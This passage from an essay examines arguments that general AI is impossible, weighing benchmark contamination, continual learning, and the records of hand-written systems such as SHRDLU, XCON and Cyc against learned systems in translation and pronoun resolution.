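In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith don't prove their claim that general AI is mathematically impossible. They give the halting problem as an example of a mathematical impossibility. But Turing proved that no program can solve that problem, by assuming that one could and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey existing mathematical methods, argue that each falls short, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that nothing better will ever come along. Rapaport points out that people who lived before calculus was invented couldn't have imagined it either.

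They also compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. This comparison fails for a similar reason, because a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics and a general AI would not.

Rapaport's other main objection is that an imperfect model may be enough. People have to act on incomplete models of the world, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

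Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection, and their definition of "adequate" supports them. Simon's objection applies whether or not they did. He grants that people's surroundings contain complex systems such as hurricanes, but asks whether people really cope with them. Computer models of hurricanes are flawed, but they are arguably the best tools people have. If using these models counts as coping, then coping doesn't require an adequate model. If it doesn't count, then people don't cope with hurricanes, and a machine could match people without coping with them.

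Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their book doesn't rely on an argument about coping. But their 2026 paper does rely on one, since it claims that no model can handle the changing environments in which people act. They say the human brain, unlike a machine, can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". This claim is doubtful, since children need years of upbringing. The claim also assumes that no machine could acquire the same ability, which is what they set out to show.

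The remaining argument is that engineers would have to emulate the brain. Simon distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same type. Nobody can predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but researchers can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a general AI wouldn't have to predict what any actual person will do next. It may not even have to resemble a brain, since it only needs comparable abilities. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

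Simon also doubts that computers are limited to simple, predictable behaviour. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each square on a grid switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. That rule alone produces patterns with many of the features that Landgrebe and Smith call complex. The training of a neural network has some of these features too, because its result can depend on the parameters' starting values. Engineers train such networks without first having a model that predicts everything they will do, so an engineer doesn't always need to predict a system to build it.

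### Benchmarks and new mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith also have to account for how well current systems do. They argue that high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often reflect flawed tests or contamination, where the training data included the questions and answers. Their main example is SWE-bench, which asks models to fix 2,294 real problems in open-source software. The best models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of these problems that people had checked.

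In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). They also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test meant to prevent this, leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test was also harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

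The 59.4% figure is weaker evidence for their case than it may seem. Some of the faulty tests rejected working programs, which makes a model look worse than it is. Contamination has the opposite effect, and the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. The audit also covered only problems the model had failed, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other tests. Some commercial models could guess multiple-choice options that researchers had hidden from them, presumably because the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method detects such contamination reliably in every setting. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an instance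 of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't prove general AI impossible. They also predict that machines will fail on tests with fresh material, because they think a machine cannot handle sequences of text that weren't in its training data.

Open problems in mathematics are among the newest material a model can be tested on, since it can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, the AI model Fable had helped to refute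 the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. This conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas meets a certain condition, other polynomial formulas can always undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

So Landgrebe and Smith's prediction had already failed when they published it. The models had learned from a great deal of existing mathematics and presumably combined known methods, but mathematicians do the same. These results have less bearing on whether a machine could cope with a changing household, because mathematics is a logic system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense: its rules stay the same, and a proof is either right or wrong.

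### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a related argument. They claim that an algorithm can only work within a fixed set of possibilities, so it can never discover a truly new use for an object, whereas a living thing can. Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Such uses have no definite number and no natural order, so no procedure can list them all, and nobody can deduce the next use from the ones they already know.

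Jaeger and colleagues took this further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is and which parts of its surroundings matter. They hold that no algorithm can do this, because algorithms need a well-defined problem. Organisms can, they argue, because they must constantly keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them. The argument resembles the philosophers' version of the frame problem, but adds a biological explanation of why people don't face it.

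Roli and colleagues are probably right that no list of uses could be complete. McCarthy's rowboat puzzle led to much the same conclusion, which is a good argument against trying to write everything down. But a machine may not need the list. A screwdriver can wedge a door because it is hard, thin and about the right length. A robot with a reasonable model of how hard, thin objects behave could work this out when a door keeps slamming, even if no one had mentioned it. The possibilities that a program can represent may be fixed in some sense, but fixed elements can still be combined in new ways, as people do with the letters of the alphabet when they write new books.

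Psychologists test this ability by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. On average, the chatbots' answers were more creative than the people's, though the best human answers matched or beat the chatbots'. The training data may have contained many of the same ideas, so this isn't conclusive. Naming uses for a rope on request is also easier than noticing, during another task, that a rope would help.

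Training can favour some outcomes over others even if the machine is not at risk of dying, which counts against the claim that only living things can pick out what matters. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that people chose those outcomes. That may be an important difference between machines and organisms, but it doesn't show that a machine given its goals by people could not do the work people do.

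### The big world hypothesis

Despite these objections, Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can collect examples of situations that haven't arisen yet. A system that stops learning at release will gradually encounter more situations that its training didn't cover, and its old test results will become a worse guide to how well it works.

The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton start from a similar premise but draw a constructive conclusion. Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, summarised Javed's talk on the pair's "big world hypothesis", which is that for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent (the system that acts in it). The agent therefore cannot represent the best possible way to behave and has to use approximations. Javed and Sutton conclude that it should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

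Continuing to learn can help even if the world never changes. Suppose half of all kettles take two minutes to boil a cup of water and half take four, and a robot has room for only one parameter, the number of minutes per cup. If the robot has to fix the parameter in advance, its best choice is three, which is wrong by a minute per cup in every kitchen. If it keeps learning, it can adjust the parameter to nearly two or four soon after it arrives. A robot with more parameters could remember both kinds of kettle, but Javed and Sutton expect that there will always be something else it has no room for. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024), a small agent therefore has to be good at choosing what to take in, keep and discard.

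In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised the big world hypothesis. They treated the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, as a pattern can run inside the Game of Life, so the environment has more capacity than the agent however large the agent becomes. They defined a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour keeps getting more complex but stays predictable from the agent's own experience. An agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. They designed the measure to reward continued learning, so this result is much less surprising than it sounds, and it doesn't show how much a kitchen robot would gain from continued learning.

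Sutton and Javed are more categorical in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton objects that a large language model's parameters never change while people are using it. Both doubt that developers can make up for this with artificial training data. Any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, they say, and people have to decide what goes into it. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would first have to work out what data to generate for it, unless it could learn from its own flights.

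Their criticism is partly fair. A language model can use new information in its prompt, and developers regularly release updated models, so its knowledge isn't completely fixed. But neither is the same as learning from daily work, as a robot would if it kept getting better at working in one particular kitchen. The big world hypothesis remains unproven, and it is unclear how much of this learning general AI requires.

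Continual learning is also difficult in practice. When a network trains on new material, it often loses some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable", but in experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew. Learning during use also makes safety testing harder, because a robot that keeps changing may stop behaving as it did when it passed its tests.

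## The record of writing the world down by hand

A hand-written system doesn't learn from use, so people have to make every correction and addition themselves. Several teams have tried to find out how much of the world such a system can cover, in projects that ranged from a table of toy blocks to all of common sense. These projects are the most direct evidence on whether the world is too complex for people to write down.

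### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Around 1970, Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed and rearranged toy blocks in response to typed English. Its world was a simulated table with a box, coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot hand. Winograd (1973) explained in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* why he kept this world so small. Even understanding a pronoun can require knowledge of the real world. If Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies but "they" have no money, "they" means Sam and Bill, because whoever invites usually pays. Winograd thought it would be folly to try to give a program everything that people bring to a conversation, so he chose a tiny world that he could describe to it thoroughly.

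The program was impressive in that world. When a user asked for a block taller than the one the hand was holding, it identified the block and put it in the box. After a user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it reported that there were none on the table and built one. It kept a record of its goals, so it could also explain why it had moved a block.

The program stored facts such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is red" and "B2 supports B3", along with procedures for moving things and drawing conclusions. Winograd included only the aspects of the blocks that these procedures needed, so nothing on the table could chip or slip. When a user asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, the program answered "I don't know", because there was no example on the table and it had no way of inspecting its own procedures. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

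In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), two decades later, Winograd recalled working through the published dialogue line by line. If somebody asked a question that wasn't in it, "there was some probability it would answer it". He had never tried to make the program good enough for other people to use, because he was under pressure to produce a demonstration. He thought this habit had hurt AI by producing "Potemkin villages" that looked good in the demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally.

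SHRDLU didn't extend to other environments, but nobody had put much work into extending it, so it is weaker evidence about the limits of hand-written knowledge than its fame suggests. Winograd turned away from this kind of AI after he read Dreyfus's criticism and met the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores, with whom he later developed software that helps people work together.

### XCON and the upkeep of rules

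The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation spent years developing a hand-written program first called R1 and later XCON. Digital let customers choose from a large number of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind, and somebody had to check that the parts in each order would work together. McDermott (1980) reported in *R1* that Digital's manufacturing staff regularly used the program to check orders for one model of computer, correct them where necessary, and draw diagrams of how the components should go together.

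XCON is an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge in the form of if-then rules. One of its rules is, roughly, that if a cabinet contains a module, has room for a power supply and doesn't have one available, the program should add a supply of the right voltage to the order. In 1980 it had 772 rules, 106 of which only produced output. For each of the others, on average only three rules could apply immediately before it and three immediately after, so the program could usually find its next step without a long search.

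By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, about eight times the original 772, according to Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. About half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. At the same rate, the original rules would have needed fewer than two changes a day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway reports that it was getting harder to change, so the upkeep presumably grew faster than the number of rules. Digital was already writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

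Rules become harder to change partly because a new one can interfere with old ones. A set of 772 rules contains about 300,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but whoever adds a rule has to know which ones do. Digital's staff came to think that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Even so, XCON paid for itself. In *Cyc*, a 2025 history of a later project, Yuxi Liu puts the savings at 40 million dollars a year. If one person's work cost about 100,000 dollars a year, as it did on that later project, the savings would have paid for about 400 people.

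XCON had an advantage that a kitchen robot would lack. Digital sold the components itself, so its engineers could find out how any two of them fitted together and could describe a new part before customers ordered it. New products presumably caused much of the yearly change in XCON's rules. It doesn't follow that half of all common-sense rules would need to change every year, since facts such as that a cup with no bottom won't hold tea don't go out of date.

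### Why Lenat chose to enter common sense by hand

Expert systems are brittle: they work well within their domain but fail absurdly just outside it. The American computer scientist Doug Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it about the reddish spots. He didn't think engineers could reach general AI by joining many expert systems, since each one simplified the world in a different way.

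Lenat had also watched two of his own programs stop producing interesting results, as Liu recounts. AM, which he wrote for his 1976 doctorate, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers, but eventually produced little except trivia. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a war-game tournament with a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, though he gave himself 60% of the credit. EURISKO eventually stopped producing interesting results too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge.

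Another of his reasons was that a program would need common sense to read, but would have to read to acquire common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, compared two sentences in which the police arrest demonstrators, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated it. A reader who knows something about police and demonstrators can easily tell who "they" are, but Lenat argued that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such questions. He thought people would have to enter the first million or so facts by hand.

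He began in 1984 with a project called Cyc, at a research consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. In 1995 the project moved to his own company, Cycorp.

### What Cyc's knowledge looks like

Many of Cyc's facts are too obvious for anyone to print. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Cyc's staff entered each fact as an assertion in a formal language called CycL. Slightly simplified, two assertions might be

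`(isa Socrates Human)`

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

The first states that Socrates is human and the second that anything human is mortal, so Cyc can work out that Socrates is mortal.

Ordinary events take more thought to represent. Cyc's staff gave each event its own name and attached its details as separate assertions. For "Anna gave Ben a cup", these would include the giver, the receiver and the object. A single relation between the two people and the cup would leave no room to add that it happened on Tuesday, or in the kitchen. The project hired philosophers partly to work out such schemes.

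Cyc's staff could easily leave something out. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. The staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but hadn't thought to add that a statue has to keep more or less its original shape.

Most assertions also have exceptions. Lenat explains that the team at first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They then treated most assertions as true by default and added statements that one assertion was more likely than another. Cyc then compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

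Contradictions are more dangerous, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. If a database implies both that Anna can see Ben's nose and that she can't, a program can use the two statements to prove any other statement, true or false. Lenat's team dealt with this by putting each assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories, which have explicit assumptions. The assertion that people can see each other's noses belongs to a context in which there is enough light, and a context for total darkness can contain the opposite. Cyc can use an assertion from one context in another if it also carries over any assumptions that the two don't share. Incompatible beliefs can also go in separate contexts, so that Jesus is the son of God in one and God has no son in another.

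This prevents a local contradiction from spreading but creates more work. By 2010 there were over 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in a hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion. Dreyfus had argued that a program with a written description of each context would still have to recognise which context it was in. In Cyc, people did some of this in advance when they decided where each assertion belonged.

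### How Cyc's designers kept inference fast

CycL can express complicated statements about beliefs, wishes and other assertions, and a program cannot draw every valid conclusion from statements in a language that expressive. Lenat's team gave up on completeness and tried to reach useful conclusions quickly. They separated Cyc's knowledge from its reasoning methods, calling these the epistemological and heuristic levels, much as McCarthy and Hayes had divided the problem of AI in 1969. People wrote assertions in one form, and Cyc translated them into other forms that suited particular kinds of reasoning.

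Some shortcuts saved a great deal of writing. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and a separate rule for each pair, such as one saying that surgeons are rarely masons, would have meant writing up to a million rules. Lenat notes that it was enough to assert once that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other.

Each of Cyc's specialised reasoning programs handled a narrow kind of question, such as which categories exclude each other. There were 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. They posted their results on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could use them. If the specialised programs failed, Cyc could use a general theorem prover, but by 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched it off permanently.

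People had to supply many of these shortcuts too, so making Cyc's reasoning manageable added to what they had to write down. When Cyc took too long over a question, the staff asked a human expert how they would answer it quickly, then wrote the expert's method into the system.

### The estimates and the outcome

Lenat's first published plan for Cyc, in 1985, was to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles. Most were one paragraph long, and a paragraph took one person about a day, so the job would take 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. The team soon decided that encyclopedias were the wrong material, because they leave out what every reader already knows. In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would require 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

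| Stage | Person-years | Amount of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in 1985 | 150 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles |
| Estimate in 1986 | 350 | 250,000 rules |
| Reached by 1995 | About 100 | About 1 million assertions |
| Reached by 2022 | About 2,000 | About 30 million assertions |

The figures for 1995 are Lenat's own. Those for 2022 are Liu's, who puts the total cost at about 200 million dollars.

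Cyc took nearly six times as much work as Lenat estimated in 1986, and he underestimated the amount of knowledge it would need by much more. His estimate implied that each person would enter about 700 rules a year. By 1995, the team had averaged roughly 10,000 assertions per person-year and entered four times as many as he had estimated Cyc would need, but Cyc was still far from finished.

The comparison is rough because many assertions are simpler than rules. Lenat later said that one rule took about 80 minutes to enter, including testing. At that rate, 30 million assertions would have taken about 20,000 person-years, ten times the actual figure, so most must have been much quicker to produce.

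### The point at which Cyc was supposed to start reading

Lenat always planned to enter by hand only enough knowledge for Cyc to learn the rest by reading and talking to people, and later by doing experiments. Around 1990 he expected Cyc to reach this point in 1994 or 1995, with about 10 million facts. In 1995, when Cyc had a million assertions, he wrote that he had very high hopes for reading and learning over the next ten years. In 2001 he forecast that it would have 100 million assertions by 2007.

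In 2015, Lenat said that the work of priming Cyc with knowledge was 95% done, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. But in 2023, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each new axiom by hand.

The prediction about 10 million facts was wrong, since Cyc reached three times that number without learning to read on its own. A higher threshold might still exist, but Lenat had no reliable way to calculate one. Marvin Minsky's estimate, for example, assumed that people are awake for 200,000 hours before the age of 21 and learn four concepts an hour, for a total of 800,000 concepts. But somebody who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for only about 123,000 hours by then.

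The main obstacle was translating English into CycL. In 2006, the team reported on a system that generated possible translations and used Cyc to check them. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting CycL sentences to be correct, so people had to check every sentence to keep the wrong ones out of Cyc.

From a detailed history, we can learn that this was the step that failed and how much work went into everything else. We can't learn whether a better-designed Cyc would have learned to read, or whether ten times the money would have helped, because there was only one Cyc. Its budget of 200 million dollars over four decades was also not enormous. Liu puts the cost of training a large neural network at about 100 million dollars, so Cyc cost about as much as two training runs. The company ABBYY spent over 80 million dollars on rule-based translation through a similar universal language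 and also gave up. That makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but two failures don't prove that a third attempt would fail.

### What customers used Cyc for

Cycorp supported itself by building narrower systems for paying customers. For years, about half of its revenue came from US government agencies, and it also worked for banks, drug companies and an oil company. From 2004 to 2008 it maintained a database of over 200,000 assertions about terrorists and their attacks. An intelligence specialist with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour, because the system parsed part of each sentence and let the specialist correct the result.

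Another project about terrorism showed that brittleness remained a problem. One of Cyc's scenarios for an attack on the Hoover Dam involved a thousand dolphins carrying explosives, even though the dam is on a river in the desert.

At the Cleveland Clinic, medical researchers used Cyc to turn questions about heart patients into database queries. A researcher typed a question and selected from fragments of meaning that Cyc suggested, so Cyc didn't have to interpret free-form English by itself. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base.

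This is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful in a specialised job. However, an assertion can appear in a chain of reasoning without being necessary for the answer. Measuring how much the general knowledge contributed would have required comparing Cyc with an ordinary database system on the same questions. Liu found no sign that Cyc gave its customers an advantage over such systems, and quotes an anonymous former employee who suspected that some customers would have done better with specialised software.

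Cycorp also never published results on a public benchmark. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who are sympathetic to hand-written knowledge, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Outsiders couldn't easily evaluate it themselves. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc, a free subset, in 2017, and didn't reply when Liu asked about benchmarks. It is therefore hard to be sure how good Cyc was, but if it had outstanding common sense, Cycorp would have had a strong commercial reason to demonstrate it.

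### The case for Cyc, and what language models changed

In his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, the year he died, Lenat listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its conclusions and weighing arguments for and against them. Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the assertion that supports it. The language models of the time often made things up, and their explanations didn't necessarily match how they had reached their answers. Hand-written knowledge has a real advantage here, because if Cyc gives a hospital a wrong answer, somebody can find the faulty assertion and correct it. That is far harder in a language model with billions of parameters.

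The economist Robin Hanson defended the project in a 2008 blog post, "I Heart CYC". He agreed with Lenat that a system's intelligence depends more on how much it knows than on a clever design. Language models largely support this view, since much of their ability comes from the amount of text they learned from. But they refute Lenat's claim that a system needs a large stock of hand-written common sense before it can learn much by reading.

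Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's answers and reject false ones, and the model could translate text into CycL or suggest new assertions. This would almost reverse the original plan, in which hand-written knowledge was supposed to make reading possible, because a system that had learned to read from raw text would help supply the knowledge.

Researchers have since tried parts of this. In 2023, Constantine Nakos and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University, whose program's knowledge base builds on OpenCyc, described using a small language model, BERT, alongside their hand-written system for understanding English. The same year, Liangming Pan and colleagues published Logic-LM, a system in which a language model translated a problem into formal logic and a separate program worked out the answer. If the program detected an error in the translation,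 the model used the error message to revise it. On five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM raised accuracy by an average of 39% over asking the model directly, and by 18% over asking it to reason step by step.

The gain may be smaller with today's models, which reason much better on their own. The problems in the Logic-LM experiment mostly included the facts needed to solve them, so it tested the value of formal reasoning but not whether a database like Cyc's would add anything to what a language model has already learned.

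## Hand-written and learned systems tested on the same tasks

Cycorp never entered Cyc in a public contest against a learned system, but researchers have often tested hand-written and learned systems on the same task. Machine translation has the longest record of such tests, and the hand-written systems did better in the early ones.

### Translation and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the early 1950s, but he came to think that fully automatic, high-quality translation could not be achieved. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued this using the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who is looking for his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have a different word for each.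 Every reader knows that the pen in the story is the enclosure, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out.

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, because the sizes of pens and toy boxes are not in the text. A program that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misread "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

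When he told colleagues this, they asked why nobody could just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer endless other facts, such as that it has more than five and fewer than nine. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences on the same occasions. He was therefore arguing both that the world is too complex to write down and that it is too complex to reason over.

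Bar-Hillel also warned against extrapolating from partial success. Suppose a program translating a 20-word sentence has found the only suitable translation for 16 of the words but still has three candidates for each of the other four. It has cut the number of possible versions from tens of thousands to 3^4 = 81, but he thought that the remaining work would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few percent could never be completed. Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

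IBM's Candide, which translated French into English, was the first prominent attempt to get around the encyclopedia by learning. As Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, explain, it fitted a probability model to a large body of French sentences and their English translations. For a French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

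P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability that somebody would write e in English. The second is the probability that f would be its French version, which Candide estimated from the sentence pairs. Early versions calculated P(e) by predicting each word from the two words before it, which did not help with Bar-Hillel's example. The French word "parc" can mean a park or a playpen. The two words before it in English would be "in the" either way, and Candide could not use a toy box mentioned two sentences earlier.

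The US government's research agency ARPA tested Candide against commercial programs. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the January 1994 test, in which seven programs translated the same 20 French passages of 300 to 500 words. Thirty people, who didn't need to know French, judged the output. They answered six multiple-choice questions about each passage (comprehension), rated the quality of each sentence's English from 1 to 5 (fluency), and rated how much of a professional translation's content they could find in the output (adequacy). The organisers rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0, 3 became 0.5 and 5 became 1.

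| Measure | Candide | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.781 | 0.851 (XLT) | 0.684 (Systran) |
| Fluency | 0.524 | 0.554 (XLT) | 0.339 (Winger) |
| Adequacy | 0.638 | 0.786 (XLT) | 0.548 (French Assistant) |

Like most other commercial translation software of the time, XLT presumably ran on hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. If so, a hand-written system beat the learned one on every measure.

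But experience in use may have mattered more than method. In the Spanish test, SPANAM, which the Pan American Health Organization had built for its own documents, scored highest. Pangloss, a three-university research system that relied on knowledge of the world and of grammar, scored lowest on all three measures. Its adequacy score was 0.377, against 0.719 for SPANAM. White and colleagues concluded that a variety of approaches had merit, particularly after years of use. In the Japanese test, the winner could depend on the measure chosen. A system that mixed statistics with linguistic rules came first in comprehension but last in fluency and adequacy.

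Google replaced the rule-based software behind its translation service with a statistical system in 2007 and began to switch to neural networks in 2016. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants in the 2025 round of WMT, the field's annual contest, used large language models. Professional annotators marked errors in the output of 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations commissioned by the organisers reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

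So Bar-Hillel's 1962 prediction was wrong. Machines have clearly done more than approach the quality of qualified translators, even if a commissioned translation isn't necessarily the best a person could produce. Kocmi and colleagues also found weaknesses, such as with specialised terms, unusual spelling and grammatical gender. Literary texts were the easiest material, which few people would have guessed in 1960, and speech was the hardest, probably because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts.

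Hand-written translation systems have not quite disappeared. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists among the 2026 entrants a system for English and Northern Sami, built by combining existing dictionaries and rules. Northern Sami has only about 25,000 speakers, so there is little text for a model to learn from, but learned systems also entered for that language pair.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 entries before the official human results came out. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3. The best automatic systems averaged about 4.5, and translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. Bar-Hillel had recommended having people edit machine output, since he thought that accepting the need for a human editor removed the greatest obstacle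 to practical machine translation. However, Kim and colleagues point out that the language model may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does.

Another problem with automatic judging is that models sometimes mark their own translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, gives scores out of 100 on the 2026 test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, but it was one of the two models that did the marking. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no part in the marking, scored 89.5, and Microsoft's dedicated translation service scored 66.5. People aren't ideal judges either. When ten annotators compared pairs of translations, they agreed with a panel of experts about which was better only 54.7% of the time on average.

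The same paper suggests that Bar-Hillel was partly right about the last few percent. In 5,000 samples of real-world text, Tencent's previous model left something out or added something in 21.2% of its translations. The new model reduced that share by 74%, which still leaves such errors in about one translation in 18. But effort can remove errors of this kind, since most of them went away within one generation of the model.

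Bar-Hillel was right that a good translator has to know something about the sizes of pens and toy boxes, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia for the machine. People had already written much of it for each other, and a language model can learn from that text without anyone converting it into facts and rules.

### Pronouns that only common sense resolves

Lenat had argued that statistics about words would never settle who "they" are in a sentence about police and demonstrators. Hector Levesque turned this kind of sentence into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he and colleagues described in full in 2012. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which the same pronoun refers to different things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase.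 A program that guesses gets half of them right. Levesque wanted sentences whose pronouns a program couldn't resolve by counting which words tend to occur together.

Early systems reasoned with explicit knowledge. In 2014, Peter Schüller showed how a program could resolve a handful of schemas if somebody supplied the relevant background facts. In 2015, Arpit Sharma and colleagues automated part of that work. Their program turned a sentence into a logical structure, searched the web for another sentence with a similar structure, and used it as the missing knowledge. They tested it on 71 questions covering only two types of schema. It answered 49 correctly and four incorrectly, and left 18 unanswered. At a public contest in 2016, entrants had to get 90% of the questions right to reach the second round, and the best got 58%.

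Language models made the logical structure unnecessary. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used language models to calculate which version was more probable. If "because the trophy is too big" gets a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too big", the answer is the trophy. This method correctly answered 63.7% of the standard set of 273 questions. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model on about 40,000 new questions of the same type and reached 90.1%, close to human performance.

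The result has less to do with common sense than Levesque had hoped. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations gave away the answer to 37 of the 273 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore removed questions with such clues from their own collection, WinoGrande. The best model at the time scored 79% on WinoGrande, and people scored 94%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the original test's designers, accepted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that language models had beaten the original test, but doubted that it had measured what it was meant to.

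Lenat's argument still fails despite these doubts, because systems that learn statistically from text now resolve such pronouns about as well as people do. Researchers no longer treat the original questions as a serious test of new models.

### Learned and hand-designed features in photographs

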